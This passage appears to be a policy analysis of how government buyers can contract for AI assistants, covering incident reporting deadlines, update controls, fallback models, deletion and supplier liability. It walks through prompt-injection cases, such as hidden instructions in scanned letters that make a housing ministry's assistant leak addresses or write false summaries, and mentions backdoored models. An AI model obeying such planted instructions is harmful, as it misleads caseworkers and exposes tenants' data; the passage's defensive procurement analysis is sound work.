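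PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* describes similar deadlines in the June draft for incidents affecting contractors or third parties that handled government data. The draft would also have required contractors to complete the incident form of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency. An officer who wants these duties should check whether the final text includes them and add any that are missing to the order.

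DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, has for much longer required defence contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause defines an incident as an action taken through computer networks that results in a compromise, or in an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or its information. The contractor must search for signs of what the attacker reached and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting.

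The main limit of the DFARS clause is that it mostly concerns contractors' own unclassified systems that hold sensitive defence information. A developer that processes such information on its own servers may have to report a break-in there, but the clause isn't designed for a model running on the Pentagon's classified network. The clause is also written for break-ins. If the post room scans a paper letter containing a hidden instruction for the model, it isn't obvious that the sender acted "through the use of computer networks".

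In July, the Department of War (2026) suspended the next phase of its CMMC certification scheme but kept the clause as a baseline, so contractors still have to report incidents. The department's buyers may still ask for self-assessments at the scheme's two lower levels, but the department will have less independent evidence that contractors can detect incidents.

### The Senate bill on large AI contractors

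In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would add a reporting rule designed for AI companies. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue regulations for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to further conditions.

According to Vincent, these companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue was material. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights, past evasions of safeguards and unprompted actions by a model. They would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and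 complete.

A buyer would learn more about access under the bill than under the GSA or DFARS clause. With a list of people who can reach the weights, the Pentagon could assess the threat from a hostile engineer at the developer, which it can hardly do from a description of the finished product. The seven-day rule also covers flaws that nobody has yet used in an attack.

The bill's threshold is less convincing. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic and three competitors were worth up to $200 million each, so a company might receive much less. A small integrator with a $5 million contract could be better placed to leak an assistant's documents than the company that trained the model, but the bill would not cover the integrator.

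The bill was a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October, and news outlets had reported no further action by early December. It would create duties only if Congress passed it, and suppliers would then have to wait for the regulations.

| Rule | What the supplier must report | Start of the 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | A material violation of the clause | The violation, on Wiley's wording |
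| DFARS 252.204-7012 | A cyber incident, mainly on contractors' unclassified systems holding sensitive defence information | Discovery |
| Senate bill (not law) | A national security incident, such as theft of weights | Discovery |

### Testing the definition on three cases

Suppose first that a landlord sends a letter telling the assistant to search for a tenant's new address, and the software blocks the search. FISMA's definition might cover this as a threat to violate a security policy, and the phrase "potentially adverse effect" in the DFARS clause is broad enough that one could argue it applies too. But the GSA clause wouldn't normally require notice, because the contractor has met its obligations. Immediate notice would also be a nuisance, because a public inbox may receive such letters every week, and officials who get a warning about each one will stop reading the warnings.

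The ministry still needs to know about blocked attacks, because someone who has failed 40 times will probably try again. The integrator could send a monthly count and notify the ministry immediately if one sender keeps trying or an attack gets through any barrier.

A prompt injection can also succeed without any data leaving the system. For example, it could produce a false summary that leads a caseworker to close a tenant's complaint, and the tenant could lose their home as a result. This is an incident under FISMA's definition, which covers the integrity of information as well as its confidentiality. The DFARS clause could also apply if the attack happened on a system the clause covers. A contract that defines an incident as "unauthorised disclosure of data" would not cover it.

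If the contractor's safeguards met every duty in the GSA clause and the attack still worked, the contractor could argue that there was no violation to report. To cover this case, the ministry should define an incident as any input that makes the assistant disclose, alter or act on information without authority.

In the hardest case, another customer discovers the problem. A bank's testers find that a particular sentence makes the developer's model ignore its standing instructions, and the housing ministry uses the same model. Nothing has happened at the ministry, so neither the GSA clause nor the DFARS clause clearly requires anyone to warn it. The word "imminently" in FISMA might cover this case if criminals were already sharing the sentence. The Senate bill's seven-day rule fits best, though the report would go to the Pentagon rather than the ministry.

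The developer may have promised the bank confidentiality, and early publicity could help attackers before a fix is ready. These are reasons to limit what a warning contains, but not to withhold it. The developer can describe the type of weakness and recommend a temporary defence, such as switching off database searches, without naming the bank or revealing the sentence. The ministry's contract should require this warning within a few days of the developer confirming that the weakness exists in the version the ministry uses, and immediately if someone is exploiting it.

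### When the clock starts

The starting point of the 72-hour notification period can matter more than its length. Suppose a hidden instruction in a letter causes the ministry's assistant to write a false summary on 1 June. On 11 June, an analyst at the security firm, the integrator's subcontractor, notices that the summary contradicts the letter. The firm tells the integrator on 15 June, and the integrator confirms on 22 June that the hidden instruction was the cause. Each event happens at 9 a.m.

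| Event that starts the clock | Date | Notice due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The attack occurs | 1 June | 4 June |
| The subcontractor discovers it | 11 June | 14 June |
| The integrator learns of it | 15 June | 18 June |
| The integrator confirms the cause | 22 June | 25 June |

A notification deadline that runs from the time of the attack can pass before anyone knows the attack happened. Wiley's wording for the GSA clause, "within 72 hours of a material violation", has this problem if read literally. A contractor that discovers a violation more than 72 hours old would already be late, and might be tempted to keep quiet. The officer and the contractor should agree in the order that the period begins at discovery, and define "discovery".

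A notice deadline that runs from confirmation is worse for the buyer, because the supplier controls how quickly it investigates. In the example, the notice would arrive on 25 June, 11 days later than if the deadline ran from the subcontractor's discovery. At 5,000 letters a week, the assistant would have summarised nearly 8,000 more letters in that time.

Even "discovery" leaves room for delay if it means discovery by the main contractor. If each company in a chain has 72 hours to tell the next, a report of an incident found by the cloud host could take nine days to reach the ministry through the developer and the integrator. The DFARS clause avoids this by requiring subcontractors that handle the protected information to report directly to the Pentagon. The ministry could similarly require anyone in the chain who discovers an incident to notify the ministry and the integrator at the same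 time. The integrator would have to include this duty in its subcontracts.

It is better to count an incident as discovered when a person at any company in the chain has reasonable grounds to believe that it has happened. If every automated alert counted as discovery, the detector in the earlier example would start about 50 notification deadlines a week for harmless letters. The rule that an analyst must examine each alert within one working day prevents a supplier from postponing discovery by leaving alerts unread.

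A supplier might still look less carefully for incidents, since it only has to report the ones it discovers. The ministry can reduce this incentive by treating prompt reports leniently and missed alerts seriously. It can also occasionally send a letter containing a harmless hidden instruction and measure how long the warning takes to arrive.

### What the notice should contain

A notice sent within 72 hours will be incomplete, and the contract should allow for that. The supplier can begin with what it knows:

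- when the incident began and when someone discovered it;
- the model version and configuration involved;
- what the attacker could see or change, including any log;
- which letters, summaries or files are affected;
- what the ministry should do immediately, such as returning to manual summaries;
- what the supplier still doesn't know, and when it will report again.

The third item lets the ministry update its threat-based access assessment. If the landlord only changed one summary, the ministry can correct it and strengthen a filter. If letters can trigger searches of the whole database, the attacker could reach a higher access level than the assessment allowed for, and the ministry should disconnect the database until the integrator has repaired the limit.

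The daily updates in GSA's drafts make sense while an attacker is still inside the system. They are wasteful during a six-week investigation in which nothing changes for days, and they often take time from the people needed to investigate. The ministry would get most of the benefit from daily reports until the supplier has contained the attack and weekly reports after that.

The contract should also specify where incident notices go. An email to the project manager may go unread if the manager is on holiday, and an attacker with access to the ministry's email could read it. The ministry should give its suppliers a telephone number that somebody answers at night, and a second contact outside the project in case the suspect works on it. Notices of model changes can be sent by a slower route, because their deadline serves a different purpose.

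## Controlling model updates, replacement and deletion

A test result applies only to the version and configuration tested. If testers attack the housing ministry's assistant in March and the developer installs new weights in April, the March result describes a system that is no longer in use. The result can also go out of date if the software or settings around the model change, because the assistant's behaviour depends on them too.

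| What can change | Who usually changes it | How it could weaken the ministry's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | The new version obeys hidden instructions that the old one ignored |
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | The integrator | A shorter version leaves out the warning to treat letters as information, not orders |
| Filters | The developer or the integrator | A looser filter lets through letters with invisible text |
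| Tools and permissions | The integrator | The assistant starts drafting replies, so a tenant's address could leave the ministry |
| Routing between models | The developer or the integrator | Short letters go to a cheaper model that nobody tested |

Changes in routing are easy to miss. Many AI services save money by sending simple requests to a smaller model. If the provider changes which requests count as simple, half the ministry's letters could move to a different model without any version number changing.

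The test report should therefore record all five items. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026), a law firm's alert, similarly advises contractors to keep records of the configuration and guardrails in use at the time, in case the government later finds a problem. Federal buyers have some grounds to ask for the record because, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor must provide guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed.

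### How versions can differ

An update can unintentionally make a model worse at resisting attacks. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. The ministry therefore can't assume that the old test result still holds after such an update, even if the integrator describes the change as a small improvement in style.

A new version can also fail in a way the old one couldn't. Suppose the old version skips handwriting in scanned letters and the new one can read it. The update helps tenants who write by hand, but it also lets a landlord give an instruction to the model in a faint margin note. If the ministry's test letters are all typed, they won't reveal this weakness.

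A retest therefore needs both a fixed set of letters and time for people to explore the new version. Two days might be enough for a small update, compared with the ten the ministry's testers spent before acceptance.

### What counts as a material change

A material change is a change to a model or its settings large enough to trigger a duty to notify the buyer or retest. Contracts often don't define how large that is. Treating every change as material would make the integrator wait a month even to correct a spelling mistake in the standing instructions, but a supplier allowed to decide for itself has an incentive to classify very few changes as material.

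According to Parker Poe, the examples in GSA's June 2026 draft included swapping providers, reducing data protection controls, and modifying a model to comply with a foreign government's requirement. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to replace absolute language about material changes with a risk-based standard. Its members would have to send the notices, so it has an interest in sending fewer. The request is still reasonable, for the same reason that the ministry doesn't want an immediate warning about every blocked attack. However, somebody has to judge the risk, which nobody knows until the model is retested.

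The ministry can avoid most of this argument by using facts that both sides can check. Its contract could treat a change as material if it does any of the following:

- replaces the weights, or sends any letters to a different model;
- rewrites the standing instructions, apart from corrections to spelling and layout;
- removes or loosens a filter or a limit on searches;
- gives the assistant a new tool, permission, source of documents or way to send information out;
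- lets another company, or a new group of staff, see the letters or the logs.

The first two can change the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. The others can raise the access level an adversary could reach, so the ministry should repeat its threat-based access assessment as well as the test. Any other change only needs to be logged.

### The GSA clause's terms on updates

The final GSA clause defines reportable changes by their effects. As Will quotes it, the contractor must report any "material change that materially increases" output bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of the model's answers. Zava explains that the contractor has seven calendar days after identifying a change to report it. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative impacts found.

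This duty applies even if the model keeps its name, so it is useful against unannounced changes, but it does not provide advance warning. Suppose the developer updates the model on 1 June, and on 20 June the integrator discovers that the new version obeys more hidden instructions. Notice is due by 27 June, when the assistant, at 5,000 letters a week, will have summarised about 18,500 letters since the update.

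The wording leaves two other gaps. A contractor that never tests its updates may never identify a harmful one, so the contract should require a test after each material change. The wording also may not cover new tools, since a tool can be added without weakening a guardrail or making an answer less truthful. The integrator could add the reply-drafting feature and plausibly owe the agency no notice, even though that feature would help the hostile landlord more than most changes to the weights.

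GSA's March draft would have required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a new service provider, and the June draft would have required 30 days' written notice of material changes. Neither Zava nor Will mentions an advance notice requirement in the final clause, so an officer who wants one should check the final text and add it to the order if it is missing.

### The successor model

The clause does more to help an agency prepare when a contractor plans to discontinue or replace a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. Zava gives the minimum periods as 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

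Thirty days' notice would be enough for the ministry. Its full test takes at least ten working days, which leaves about two weeks for repairs and another attempt. Fifteen calendar days contain at most 11 working days, so the same test would leave almost no time to correct anything. The shorter period makes sense if minor versions change little, but developers choose their own version numbers, and GSA's March draft did not define "major" or "minor". The ministry could ask for 30 days' notice whenever the weights change, whatever the developer calls the new version.

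The duty is weaker if a third party controls the retirement, as when an integrator resells access to a developer's model. The contractor then has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

Zava gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. An integrator that took all five business days to pass on the notice would have told its customer on 7 October. If it then took four weeks to connect the successor, the customer would have had 26 days left, and a test of ten business days would have finished on 18 November, which is tight but workable. With 30 days' notice from Anthropic, the old model would have retired before the customer could try the new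 one.

Zava advises buyers to ask for the developer's original notice alongside the integrator's migration dates. The ministry could then see whether the developer or the integrator was responsible for a delay.

### Pinning, notice, retesting and rollback

A buyer can control updates in four main ways.

| Control | What it gives the buyer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning: the system keeps using one named version | The same weights until the buyer agrees to move | It doesn't fix the instructions, filters or tools, and it ends when the developer retires the version |
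| Advance notice | Time to book testers, plan and object | It gives no evidence about how the new version behaves |
| Retesting before switchover | Evidence while the buyer can still refuse | It costs money, needs both versions at once and may miss a new kind of failure |
| Right to roll back | A way to return to the old version if a problem appears in use | It can't undo harm, it brings back old weaknesses and it needs the old version to exist |

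Pinning requires the least from the supplier, because many developers already let customers choose a version by name. The retiring Claude model's full name ended in a date, 29 September 2025, so a customer who pinned it could have kept it for about 14 months. A three-year contract could easily outlast two such versions. Pinning therefore postpones the move to a new model, and the ministry still needs a way to decide whether to accept the new one.

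Retesting before switchover improves security the most, since it is the only one of the four that shows how the new version behaves before it receives real letters. It also depends on the other three, because the ministry can't book testers without notice or compare two versions if the developer has already switched one off. Zava suggests running the successor through the same cases as the current model and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task. The ministry's comparison should also include leaks and false summaries.

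Rollback is for problems that the retest misses. The integrator should save the old weights or version name together with the old instructions, filters and tool settings, because an old model with new instructions is another untested combination. The contract should specify how long the old version stays available after the switch and how quickly the integrator must restore it. A duty officer should be able to order a rollback at night without finding the person who signed the contract. The ministry should try a rollback once before it accepts the system.

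Some harm will remain after a rollback. If a false summary led a caseworker to close a tenant's complaint, someone has to find that complaint and reopen it. A log that records which model version wrote each summary also helps with this search.

These controls cost less if the model runs on the ministry's own servers, where it doesn't change until an administrator installs an update. A developer that hosts the model has to keep old versions running on expensive machines to provide these controls, and will probably charge for this or refuse to do it after a certain date.

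### Has the update made things worse?

Suppose the ministry keeps a set of 500 especially difficult letters for comparing versions of the assistant. The assistant writes false summaries of 5 letters before an update and 15 after it. The rate has risen from 1 to 3 per cent, but some of the rise could be due to chance.

If the two groups of letters are separate random samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

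$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{500}+\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{500}} \approx 0.0088$$

or about 0.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, so it runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. A rise of zero lies outside the interval, which is fairly good evidence that the new version is worse on these letters. The test is much less informative about how much worse. The true rise could be trivial, or the failure rate could have more than quadrupled.

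The difference matters to an attacker who can keep trying. If each letter has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a false summary, a landlord who sends 20 has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. At 3 per cent per letter, that chance rises to 46 per cent.

The ministry can narrow the interval by using more letters. With 3,000 for each version and the same failure rates, it runs from about 1.3 to 2.7 points. The ministry can also narrow it with only 500 letters by sending the same ones to both versions while they are running side by side. If the new version fails on the same five letters as the old one and on ten others, the interval shrinks to about 0.8 to 3.2 points, because the difference no longer depends on which version got the harder letters. Overlapping access makes this possible even if the ministry writes new letters for each retest to keep the developer from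 training on them.

A supplier may say that a small test found "no significant difference". Suppose the new version had failed on 9 separate letters out of 500 instead of 15. The measured rise would be 0.8 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to 2.3. The interval includes zero, so the update might be harmless, but it also includes a rise that would more than triple the failure rate. The ministry should decide in advance how large a rise it could tolerate, such as 1 point, and accept the update only if the whole interval lies below that limit. Here it would need to test more letters before deciding.

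The ministry also shouldn't compare too many measures at once. If it checks 20 measures with 95 per cent intervals and nothing has changed, about one will still appear to have changed by chance. The ministry can base its decision on leaks and false summaries, and use the other measures to look for problems worth testing again.

### Freezing the system or fixing it quickly

A term forbidding all changes without the ministry's consent looks safest. It keeps the test result valid. It also helps against an adversary who controls the supplier, because a foreign government that orders the developer to prepare a special version still needs the ministry to accept it.

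A frozen system keeps its known weaknesses. Attackers can practise against it, and a trick that works will keep working until the freeze ends. Suppose the system receives five letters a week with a hidden instruction that makes it write a false summary half the time. If a fix has to wait 30 days for a full evaluation, the system will produce about 11 false summaries in the meantime.

An untested fix can do more damage than the attack. For example, the integrator might respond within an hour by blocking every letter that contains the word "ignore", because the hidden instruction starts with it. But tenants often write that their landlord ignores them. If the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the ministry's mail, it stops 50 letters a week, or more than 200 in the same 30 days. Blocked letters may be easier to recover than a complaint that a caseworker has closed, but tenants with no heating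 may not be able to wait 30 days.

The contract can let the supplier install an urgent fix immediately if the fix only restricts the system, for example by blocking a type of input, narrowing a permission or disconnecting a tool. Other updates would not qualify, even if the supplier called them urgent. The supplier would tell the ministry at the same time, send blocked letters to a caseworker and keep the previous configuration ready. The ministry would test the fix within five working days and then accept, change or remove it.

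New weights should rarely qualify. If the developer finds a serious flaw in the model, the integrator can usually disconnect the database or return to manual summaries while the ministry tests the replacement. The exception is a model with a suspected backdoor, which the ministry should switch off at once and not replace with an untested version from the same source. Ordinary security patches for servers and other software can follow the ministry's existing rules, provided they don't alter the five items in the configuration record.

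### When a model disappears

None of the four controls helps much if the model becomes unavailable to everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A customer that had pinned either model could not have kept using it on Anthropic's servers, and customers can't rely on a promise of 30 days' notice when the supplier doesn't choose the withdrawal date.

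An assistant that depended on one of those models would have needed a substitute for 19 days. The housing ministry would receive about 13,600 letters in that time. If a caseworker needs six minutes to read and summarise each one, the work would occupy about 15 people full-time. A ministry that has moved those people to other jobs can't simply go back to handling letters by hand.

Buyers can also lose a supplier for much longer. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology during the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon. The federal appeals court in Washington later backed the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its supply chain. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's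 products entirely. Extra staff might cover a 19-day gap, but a buyer facing a permanent ban needs another model.

Zava recommends a "warm fallback", meaning a substitute that is already connected and ready to use. The ministry could use a model from a different developer or an open-weight model on its own servers. It should check that the substitute doesn't depend on the same cloud host or government permission as the main model. Two models from one developer would not have protected against an order covering both.

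The fallback needs its own adversarial evaluation, with the instructions and filters it would use in service. An attacker who knows that the fallback is weaker may try to force a switch to it. For example, a landlord might flood the post room with scanned pages because the system sends letters to the fallback whenever the main model is busy. The ministry could prevent this by requiring a person to approve the switch and keeping the fallback disconnected from the database until it passes the same leak test.

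Switching also requires the ministry to have its own data in a usable form. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to provide tools for exporting conversation histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases in open formats, completely enough to rebuild the data in another system. According to Parker Poe, the June draft also includes a portability duty. A buyer should test the export during the pilot, because a supplier that has just lost permission to operate may not have staff available to help.

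### Deletion at closeout

When the contract ends, copies of the ministry's data may remain in places officials have forgotten. The final GSA clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom developments, which Zava says expressly include "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". The duty extends to copies, backups and derivatives unless the government directs otherwise in writing.

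Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent passages of text, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. An index organises them for searching, and a cache holds temporary copies to make the system faster. The March draft covered fine-tuned models only through its definition of custom developments and didn't mention the other three. Naming all four is an improvement, because a contractor could delete every uploaded letter in good faith but forget the model it had trained on them, which might have memorised a tenant's address.

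The ministry probably won't be able to keep the fine-tuned model. Under the March draft, the government would have owned its custom developments while the supplier kept the base model, and a fine-tuned copy of a closed model contains both. The ministry should instead keep the data it used for fine-tuning, its standing instructions and its test letters. It can use these to customise another model, though it will have to test the result from the beginning. It should export everything and check that the files open before it lets the contractor delete anything.

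The contractor must document the deletion in writing. Zava advises buyers to ask for the format of that record before they sign, and to check that it covers the weights, indexes and caches as well as uploaded files. A useful record would identify each item, where it was stored, who deleted it and when, and when the last backup expires. It should also include old model versions, since an integrator that has fine-tuned six successive models and kept each for a possible rollback may have six sets of weights to delete. Deleting each set as soon as its rollback period ends would be safer.

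No record can prove that nobody kept a copy. The ministry can rely less on the supplier's word by having the supplier encrypt stored data with a key that the ministry controls. When the ministry destroys the key at closeout, any forgotten backup becomes unreadable. This doesn't protect against an engineer who copied letters while the assistant was processing them, since the system has to decrypt a letter before the model can summarise it.

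Deletion can also destroy evidence of an undetected attack. The ministry's own copy of the logs will cover much of this risk, but investigators may need the weights to check for a backdoor. If anyone suspects one, the contracting officer should use the exception for written directions to order the contractor to preserve that version, encrypted and disconnected from all other systems, until the investigation ends.

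## Making the terms bind: subcontractors, bargaining power and penalties

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it, and the company that signs to supply an AI system often can't do what it has promised. The housing ministry may have a written promise that nobody will retain its tenants' letters, while the developer, which is best placed to retain them, has never seen it.

### One promise and four companies

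Suppose the ministry buys its assistant through a reseller. The reseller hires the integrator, the integrator pays for access to the developer's model, and the developer rents servers from a cloud host. The ministry's contract with the reseller forbids anyone to keep a letter once the assistant has summarised it.

| Link in the chain | How the promise can fail |
|---|---|
| Ministry to reseller | The reseller agrees, but it never touches the letters and can't check who keeps them |
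| Reseller to integrator | The reseller uses its ordinary subcontract, which protects "confidential information" but doesn't mention logs or caches |
| Integrator to developer | The integrator accepted the developer's standard terms by ticking a box. They let the developer keep prompts for 30 days to look for abuse |
| Developer to cloud host | The host's nightly backup copies whatever the developer has stored, and keeps it for longer |

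The term has to be carried through three subcontracts to reach the host. Even if each subcontract had a 90 per cent chance of including it intact, the term would reach the host only about 73 per cent of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$).

If someone steals 10,000 letters from the developer's servers, the ministry can usually claim only against the reseller, the only company it has a contract with. The reseller may be able to recover the money from the integrator, but the integrator probably can't recover it from the developer, which did what its terms allowed. The loss therefore falls on companies that had no control over the servers, and a small one may go bankrupt before paying.

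The law firm Baker Botts raised a similar example against GSA's March 2026 draft. A 200-person company sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through its schedule contract. Under the draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every provision, although its only agreement with that provider was a click-through contract it couldn't negotiate. Schedule holders would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place on the schedule. A firm that depended on federal sales would have been tempted to sign without knowing whether its provider complied, and Baker Botts predicted that such firms would do so.

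### What the GSA clause makes contractors pass on

A flow-down requires the main contractor to impose a contract term on its subcontractors. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the final GSA clause applies this requirement to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. A company counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles that data itself. GSA's June draft relied on job titles such as "LLM Developer" and "LLM System Integrator", but the final text drops those definitions.

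If the ministry were an American agency, its cloud host would be hard to classify. The host clearly handles the letters, but it could argue that it operates servers, not a language model. The contracting officer could avoid this argument by naming the host in the order.

A flow-down clause binds the developer only if the developer signs it. A 200-person contractor is unlikely to persuade a developer with millions of customers to sign, and if the developer refuses, the contractor has to find another model or break its contract with the buyer.

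GSA also made the clause prevail over conflicting commercial terms, including those that people accept by clicking a button or just by using a website. This protects an agency if one of its employees clicks "I agree" on a page that lets the supplier train on government data. It gives much less protection when the contractor gets the AI from a separate developer, because the clause settles which terms apply between the agency and the contractor. The developer's terms still apply between the developer and the contractor unless the developer has accepted the flow-down. The contractor may therefore have promised the agency that nobody will keep the data and also given the developer permission to keep it.

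Several duties require the contractor only to make an effort. According to Will, the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. For other duties, such as making the model's answers accurate, "reasonable efforts" are enough. American courts don't agree on how these phrases differ. Under either phrase, a contractor can fail to deliver and still comply, so an agency seeking a remedy has to show that the contractor didn't try hard enough.

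The officer can make this easier to judge by writing the effort into the order as steps the agency can check. For example, the order could require the contractor to ask the developer in writing, within ten days after award, to switch off storage, and to give the agency the reply. If the developer refused, the contractor would have to propose another model.

### The right to suspend and the cap on costs

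The government's strongest remedy under the clause is its right to suspend use of the model at any time. An officer who suspects that the assistant is leaking addresses can switch it off the same day, without first proving a breach or going to court.

But suspension also hurts the agency, which loses the assistant and may have nobody free to do the assistant's work. A supplier that knows this may not take the threat of suspension seriously. The threat is more credible if the agency has a tested fallback. The order should also state whether the agency keeps paying during a suspension.

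If the government terminates the contract for cause (because the contractor is at fault), the contractor may have to pay for removing the system. The March draft exposed contractors to "reasonable decommissioning costs" if they lost a contract for breaking its political-neutrality terms, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The June draft capped this liability and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, as Crowell & Moring report. The final clause sets the cap at 25 per cent of the affected order.

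Suppose an agency places a $400,000 order and later spends $180,000 on exporting its data, checking that the contractor deleted it and retraining staff. The contractor owes at most $100,000, and the agency pays the other $80,000. If the assistant began as a $60,000 pilot and spread through the agency without a larger order, the cap is $15,000. The cap helps small suppliers, which can price or insure a known maximum, but it also gives agencies a reason to replace a pilot order with a larger one once people depend on the system.

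The cap covers the cost of removal but not the harm from a leak, where the FAR's long-standing terms for commercial purchases favour the supplier. Under these terms, once the government has accepted a product, the contractor generally doesn't have to pay for the further consequences of a defect unless it gave an express warranty. An agency that had to write to 10,000 tenants about a leak might therefore bear the cost itself. A warranty that the assistant can't retrieve records from outside the sender's case would put the agency in a much better position.

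### What the objections changed

Industry's main complaint was that the drafts put duties on companies that couldn't perform them. Developers of open models objected that they might never see government data, and the Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to exempt developers that don't host a service. The revised terms largely meet these objections, because the flow-down now depends on whether a company handles the data.

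Companies that build products on other people's models got less of what they wanted. Will reports that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's AI. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to exempt service providers unless they built custom systems for the government, arguing that the others probably couldn't comply. GSA kept the main contractor responsible and applied the terms to ordinary commercial products, but softened the duty to vet suppliers.

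These groups' members would have to pay for compliance, but their point about control is sound. Still, if the contractor isn't responsible for the model and the developer hasn't signed anything, the agency can't enforce the terms against anyone. GSA's compromise at least gives the agency one company to enforce them against.

Civil society groups mostly objected to the terms on political neutrality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology called them a main concern in a joint letter. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still supply related documents on request and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Will quotes EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, who didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and feared officials could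 use it to reject companies they disliked.

The power to suspend a model at any time is useful because an officer can act quickly and without much proof. For the same reasons, an official could use it to pressure a supplier for political ends. An agency could reduce this risk by recording the reason for each suspension and having a second official review it within a few days.

### Taking the supplier's word, or an assessor's

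To check whether a supplier is keeping its promises, a buyer can ask the supplier to attest that it is, ask for a certificate from an independent assessor, or rely on legal penalties for false statements. The GSA clause relies mainly on attestation. According to Wiley, contractors demonstrate compliance by passing the terms down to subcontractors, collecting attestations from them and keeping records of their own checks.

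The Pentagon has tried all three on ordinary cybersecurity. Defence contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information had until the end of 2017 to implement 110 security requirements published by NIST. The department mostly took their word that they had done so. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors weren't consistently applying basic controls, such as requiring more than a password to log in.

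The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019. The scheme started with five levels, which the department cut to three in 2021. At level 1, companies assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 NIST requirements, and companies either assess themselves or pay an authorised assessor, depending on the contract. At level 3, which covers the most sensitive work, government assessors do the checking. A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

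CMMC began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, with self-assessments. The Pentagon planned to start requiring outside certificates widely at level 2 in a second phase a year later, but it suspended that phase in July 2026. It had estimated that a certificate would cost a small company just over $100,000 over three years, on top of the security measures. Most contractors that handle this information still assess their own security, seven years after CMMC was announced.

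In May 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, which drew lessons for AI from the cybersecurity rules. The paper is now dated, because it addressed the Biden administration's plans for buying AI, which President Trump has since replaced, and it appeared before CMMC had reached contracts. But its central concern, how to make suppliers follow a standard they have agreed to, applies just as much to the GSA clause, and the suspension of CMMC's second phase has made the problem harder.

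Section 1513 builds on CMMC where feasible, so delays in one could hold up the other.

Certification also has limits that matter more for AI than for office networks. An assessor who examines a developer's network may find that it controls passwords well, but won't learn whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a letter it is given to read. A level 2 certificate lasts three years, and the developer may replace the model several times in that time. The developer also chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient, although the risk of losing accreditation is a reason to be careful.

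### The False Claims Act

The third approach is to impose financial penalties for lying. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Baker Botts reports that insiders filed 1,297 new cases across all subjects in fiscal year 2025.

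Since 2021 the Justice Department has used the Act systematically against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. Three settlements are especially relevant to AI buyers.

- **Aerojet Rocketdyne**, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 after its former head of cybersecurity accused it of misleading the government about its compliance.
- **Guidehouse and Nan McKay**, a contractor and its subcontractor, paid $11.3 million in 2024. They had skipped required security testing of New York's website for emergency rent assistance. The state shut the site about 12 hours after launch, because applicants' personal data had become available online.
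- **MORSECORP**, a defence contractor, paid $4.6 million in 2025. It had given itself a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct it. It had also used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the Pentagon's security requirements.

The Guidehouse case shows that the Act can apply to a promise to test a system before launch, and that a subcontractor may also have to pay. MORSECORP is the best argument against relying on self-assessment alone, since the consultant scored the company 246 points lower than it had scored itself.

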